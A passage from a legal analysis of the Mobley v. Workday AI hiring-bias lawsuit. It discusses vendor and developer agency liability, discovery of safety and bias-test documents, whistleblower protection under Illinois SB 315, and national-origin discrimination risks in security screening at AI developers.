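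The federal statutes Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting him. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency cited its own guidance on AI and disparate impact and later deleted that guidance.

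### The 2024 ruling on vendors

On July 12, 2024, Lin allowed much of the revised case to continue. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they plausibly amount to a violation.

Lin rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency because an agency finds workers for employers, whereas Mobley found the jobs himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied. But Title VII and the federal age and disability statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly claimed that Workday's customers delegated such a function to it.

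Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Lin answered with a hypothetical in which a vendor sells employers a tool that it knows screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers do not know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were not liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable.

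Lin also found no reason to treat software differently from a person. In *Spirt* (1982), a federal appeals court held a pension administrator liable as an agent for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men than for women. Under Workday's theory, Lin wrote, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

Not every software company is an agent under this test. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program takes no part in the decision, and neither does the company whose email service delivers the rejections.

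Lin let the disparate impact claims continue but dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects does not prove that a company intends them. Mobley may ask to restore those claims if he finds evidence of intent. Lin also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided discrimination by its customers, because Mobley had not identified any customer that discriminated.

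Mobley's rejections were enough for this stage, but by themselves they are weak evidence of discrimination. If each application had an independent 5% chance of passing the screening, 100 straight rejections would happen about 0.6% of the time. If the chance were 2%, they would happen about 13% of the time. To prove his case, Mobley will need data on many applicants, because his own rejections don't show how often the tools advance other people.

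### The age claim becomes a collective action

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary certification to a nationwide collective action on the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) defines the group as people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and "were denied employment recommendations". People must choose to join a collective action, unlike an ordinary class action.

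Four other people over 40 supported the request. Each reported applying for hundreds of jobs through Workday and being turned down almost every time.

According to the order, one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Customers can turn it off. Workday argued that it does not recommend applicants, so the proposed group had no members. It appeared to reason that the system cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Lin disagreed, because a tool can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically.

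Workday also argued that the applicants were too different to sue together, because they had different qualifications and applied to employers that used the software differently. Lin held that they shared the central question of whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40, whereas the women in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* had no such common question.

Preliminary certification allows Mobley to notify other applicants and invite them to join, but does not establish that anyone suffered discrimination. Workday can ask Lin to break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence. Mobley may then find it harder to show that one system affected everyone similarly, especially because Lin added applicants in July 2025 whom employers had screened with HiredScore. Workday, which acquired HiredScore in 2024, had objected that the product uses different algorithms.

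The group could be very large. About 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software in the period, according to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). That figure counts applications rather than people, includes applications from people under 40, and does not show how many rejections involved AI.

### Where the case stands

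Lin approved a plan to notify applicants in December 2025. The next month, Workday argued that the federal age statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reported that the company cited two federal appeals courts that had reached this conclusion, including the one that covers Illinois. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reported that AARP, which represents older Americans, supported Mobley's reading.

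Workday lost that argument in March 2026, although Lin dismissed the California claims and a disability claim at that point, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). The age ruling remains the largest legal risk to the case, because the collective action would fail if the appeals court that covers California sided with Workday.

The plaintiffs, who by then included three more named applicants, rewrote the dismissed claims, and on June 22, 2026, Lin let the rewritten claims continue. One plaintiff says the software can pick up signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, and screen people out because of them. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

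No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The company told Reuters that the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Looking only at qualifications would be a good defense to a claim of disparate treatment, but not to one of disparate impact.

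### How California defines an agent

California's rules are broader than the federal test. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), employers made job offers conditional on a medical screening, and the screening company asked applicants intrusive health questions. The California Supreme Court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable when it carries out regulated activities as an employer's agent.

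The state's 2025 civil rights regulations apply this idea to software. They define an agent as a person who acts for an employer, "directly or indirectly", to carry out a function that employers traditionally perform or another activity the statute regulates. They list applicant screening as an example, including screening done partly or wholly by an automated system. California's rule is therefore explicit, whereas Lin had to infer from older cases that software can make a vendor an agent under federal law.

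The June 2026 ruling allows this definition to apply broadly. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that Workday tried to avoid California's law because the plaintiffs lived and applied for jobs outside the state. Lin held that the law can apply because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Workday can also be liable without proof that a customer violated the law.

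This could help the 55-year-old in Peoria. The vendor did the screening in Sacramento, so she could argue that it was the operator's agent and bring a disparate impact claim under California law. She would have no such claim if the vendor were in Chicago.

### Does the reasoning reach the model developer?

Neither *Mobley* nor *Raines* involved a company that only supplied an underlying model. Lin's test depends on what the employer delegated, so the answer probably depends on how the vendor uses the model:

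- The vendor uses the model only to convert résumés to a standard format, then scores them with its own program. The developer resembles the maker of the spreadsheet program and is very unlikely to be an agent.
- The vendor sends each résumé to the model and asks whether to advance the applicant. The model now performs the function that mattered in *Mobley*, but the developer may not know it.
- The developer sells the screener itself. It is then the vendor, and the reasoning in *Mobley* applies directly.

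The middle case is the hard one. An applicant could argue that the operator delegated screening to the vendor, which passed it on to the developer. Under agency law, an agent can appoint a subagent to do part of its work for the original employer. California's phrase "directly or indirectly" makes this argument easier. The bias may also come from associations that the model learned in training and that neither the vendor nor the operator chose.

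The developer has the better argument, at least if it sells only general access to its model. An agent ordinarily agrees to act for someone and accepts some control by them, but the developer has probably never heard of the operator. Lin also worried about a gap in which no company would be liable. Holding the vendor liable mostly closes that gap, unless the vendor goes bankrupt.

Developers might become more exposed to anti-discrimination law if they sell hiring services. In September 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a jobs platform that would use AI to match workers with employers. A service that finds candidates is closer to an employment agency than Workday's screening is, so an applicant suing over it might not need the agent theory.

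Legislatures could settle how developers and deployers share liability, as Colorado partly did by making a developer's share depend on whether the deployer used the tool as the developer intended. A similar rule would suit general-purpose models reasonably well, because it would protect a developer whose customer secretly built a résumé screener, but not one that had advertised the model for hiring.

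### What safety documents can prove

Illinois will require a large frontier developer to publish or file several kinds of safety documents, but none of them has to address bias. A public transparency report could still help the applicant because it must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. If the report recommends the model for screening résumés, it is evidence that the developer expected this use. If it forbids automated hiring decisions, it supports the developer's defense and the case against a vendor that ignored the restriction.

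Many developers publish the report as part of a longer system card, which may include bias tests that no safety law requires. A common one, the Bias Benchmark for QA, asks a model questions about people who differ in age, race and other traits to see whether it relies on stereotypes. A bad score on age would give the applicant a reason to investigate, but it would not show how the screener treated applicants for warehouse jobs.

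Other safety documents are exempt from public records laws. These exemptions keep a journalist from getting an incident report from the state, but they do not necessarily protect the report in a lawsuit. In *Friedman v. Bache Halsey Stuart Shields* (1984), a federal appeals court held that an exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act does not by itself create a privilege against disclosure in litigation. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that sensitivity alone did not protect confidential tenure reviews, and made the university hand them over in a discrimination investigation.

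In federal court, a party can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim and proportionate to the needs of the case. The applicant could use a subpoena to get documents from the developer, even if she has not sued it. SB 315 makes these documents more likely to be available, because the developer must keep redacted information for five years, and the full audit report while it deploys a model and for five years afterward. A judge could limit who sees the documents to protect trade secrets or security.

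| Document | Must it include bias results? | Is it public? | Can the applicant get it in a lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | No | Yes, with redactions | Yes, though perhaps not the redacted parts |
| Full safety audit | No | No | Only if relevant |
| Incident reports and internal-use assessments | No | No | Only if relevant, which is unlikely |
| Vendor's bias tests | No Illinois law requires them | Usually not | Not if they are privileged |
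| Operator's applicant records | No, but they may allow the calculation | No | Usually |

Relevance is therefore a bigger obstacle than secrecy. A court would learn almost nothing about age discrimination from an assessment of whether a model helps people make pathogens, and a judge could reasonably refuse to order disclosure. The applicant would benefit most from the vendor's bias tests and the operator's records, which safety law does not cover.

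She would also have to sue before she could demand any of them. Mobley got past this stage by citing the number and timing of his rejections, but someone who had applied for only one job would have much less evidence.

### How bias tests help or hurt a company

In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in *Mobley* that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret. According to Maatman and colleagues, she accepted that attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the tests were for legal advice, not business purposes. Workday had also not submitted the data to a regulator.

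The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by stating in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias. Beeler disagreed because mentioning that tests exist does not reveal the results. A vendor can therefore advertise its testing to customers and withhold the findings from the people it screened. But it generally cannot use privileged tests as evidence at trial while refusing to show them to the other side.

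Beeler also found that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because its contracts do not let it obtain that data on demand. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She encouraged the two sides to find a solution, since Workday and its customers could otherwise keep sending the plaintiffs to each other. But she ordered Workday to hand over reports on the makeup of its own workforce, because it uses the same AI tools to hire staff.

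Testing helps a company most when it leads to a correction before anyone applies. Careful testing can also support a legal defense. California courts can consider the quality of an employer's bias testing, and under federal age discrimination law an employer can defend a practice that rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Under EEOC regulations, one factor relevant to that defense is whether the employer assessed the practice's effect on older workers.

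A test can also provide much of the evidence an applicant needs. Suppose the vendor compared two models that predicted job performance equally well and had impact ratios of 0.60 and 0.89 for older applicants, then sold the one with the lower ratio because it was cheaper to run. The test would show both the disparity and a less discriminatory alternative. If the company knew it was violating the federal age statute, or recklessly ignored the possibility, a court could also double the applicant's back pay.

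Companies may respond by having lawyers run every test, as Maatman and colleagues advise. That is legitimate when a company needs legal advice, but it makes useful evidence harder to obtain. The claim to legal privilege would be weaker if the vendor used the results to choose which model to sell, because that is a business decision. Privilege would not protect a summary that a company must publish by law, as in New York City. A similar publication requirement in Illinois would give applicants evidence that neither SB 315 nor HB 3773 now provides.

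### Who protects an employee who reports bias?

Suppose an engineer at the developer discovers that the model helps users design a pathogen and also scores older applicants lower. If she reports both problems to the Illinois Attorney General, SB 315's special whistleblower protection would probably cover her report about the pathogen but not the one about older applicants.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who works solely on fairness may not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 315 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must let these employees report such concerns anonymously and must update them every month, but the act doesn't require a similar channel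 for reporting bias.

An employee who reports bias has to rely on general law. Title VII, the federal age discrimination statute and the Illinois Human Rights Act forbid retaliation against people who oppose discrimination. The Illinois Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 expressly preserves, protects an employee who believes in good faith that an employer's practice violates the law and reports it to a government body.

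These laws protect a worker at the Peoria warehouse who complains that the screener rejects older people. They protect the developer's engineer less clearly. If she finds the bias before release, no employer has used the model yet, so there may be no unlawful employment practice to oppose. After release, the discrimination may be the operator's violation rather than the developer's. A sincere belief that the developer is breaking the law may be enough to protect her under the Whistleblower Act, but uncertainty about developer liability makes her position riskier.

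Illinois could fix this by extending SB 315's protection to reports that a frontier model is likely to cause unlawful discrimination. The state could do this without requiring developers to assess bias or changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

### When security screening becomes discrimination

Safety law can also push a developer toward discrimination against its own staff. SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. A developer might respond to the risk of insider theft by barring everyone born in China from its most sensitive work.

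That policy would probably violate Title VII, which forbids discrimination by national origin. Its national security exception applies only when the government has imposed a security requirement on the job under a statute or executive order and the person has not met it. A job that legally requires a security clearance could qualify, but a developer's own fear of spying would not be enough. SB 315 does not require anyone to screen staff by birthplace.

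Requiring US citizenship instead could violate a different law. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a citizenship requirement is not automatically national origin discrimination under Title VII. But federal immigration law (8 U.S.C. 1324b) forbids employers with four or more employees from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. An employer can require citizenship if another law, regulation or government contract requires it to.

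Employers have often misunderstood export control law as requiring this. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, so the employer may need a license. But export rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum much like citizens for this purpose. The Justice Department has brought several cases against employers it accused of excluding or burdening them:

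| Employer | What the department alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance, 2018 | The law firm limited a document review project to US citizens | $132,000 penalty |
| Honda Aircraft, 2019 | Job advertisements accepted only citizens and permanent residents | $44,626 penalty |
| General Motors, 2023 | The company demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents | $365,000 penalty |
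| SpaceX, 2023 | The company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them | The department dropped the case in 2025 |

None of these cases involved an AI laboratory. SpaceX later acquired xAI, but the lawsuit concerned SpaceX's own earlier hiring, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlements are still a useful warning, because a frontier developer could make the same mistake by writing "US citizens only" in a job posting.

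Illinois law goes further than the federal statute by forbidding employers to discriminate based on "work authorization status", which covers people born abroad who are not citizens but have federal permission to work. An engineer from India on a temporary work visa generally has no claim under section 1324b if an employer rejects her for not being a citizen, but she may have one under Illinois law. If a federal export rule barred her from doing the work without a license, the employer would have a strong argument that federal law overrides Illinois law.

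A developer can reduce the risk of weight theft without sorting people by origin. It can limit access to those who need the weights, require two people to approve any transfer, and log every copy. These controls would also catch a US-born employee who sold the weights. If a project legally requires an export license, the developer can check each person's status under that rule after making a job offer, and keep this check separate from the verification of permission to work, unlike General Motors, which had combined the two.

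Screening users raises similar issues. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate against customers by national origin, citizenship or immigration status. In *White v. Square* (2019), the state's supreme court held that someone who visits a website intending to use its service can challenge discriminatory terms without first accepting them. A developer that closed the accounts of Chinese citizens living in California could therefore face a claim, unless federal law required the closures. A policy Anthropic announced in September 2025 carries much less risk, because it excludes companies with majority ownership from countries such as China and does not classify individuals by nationality.
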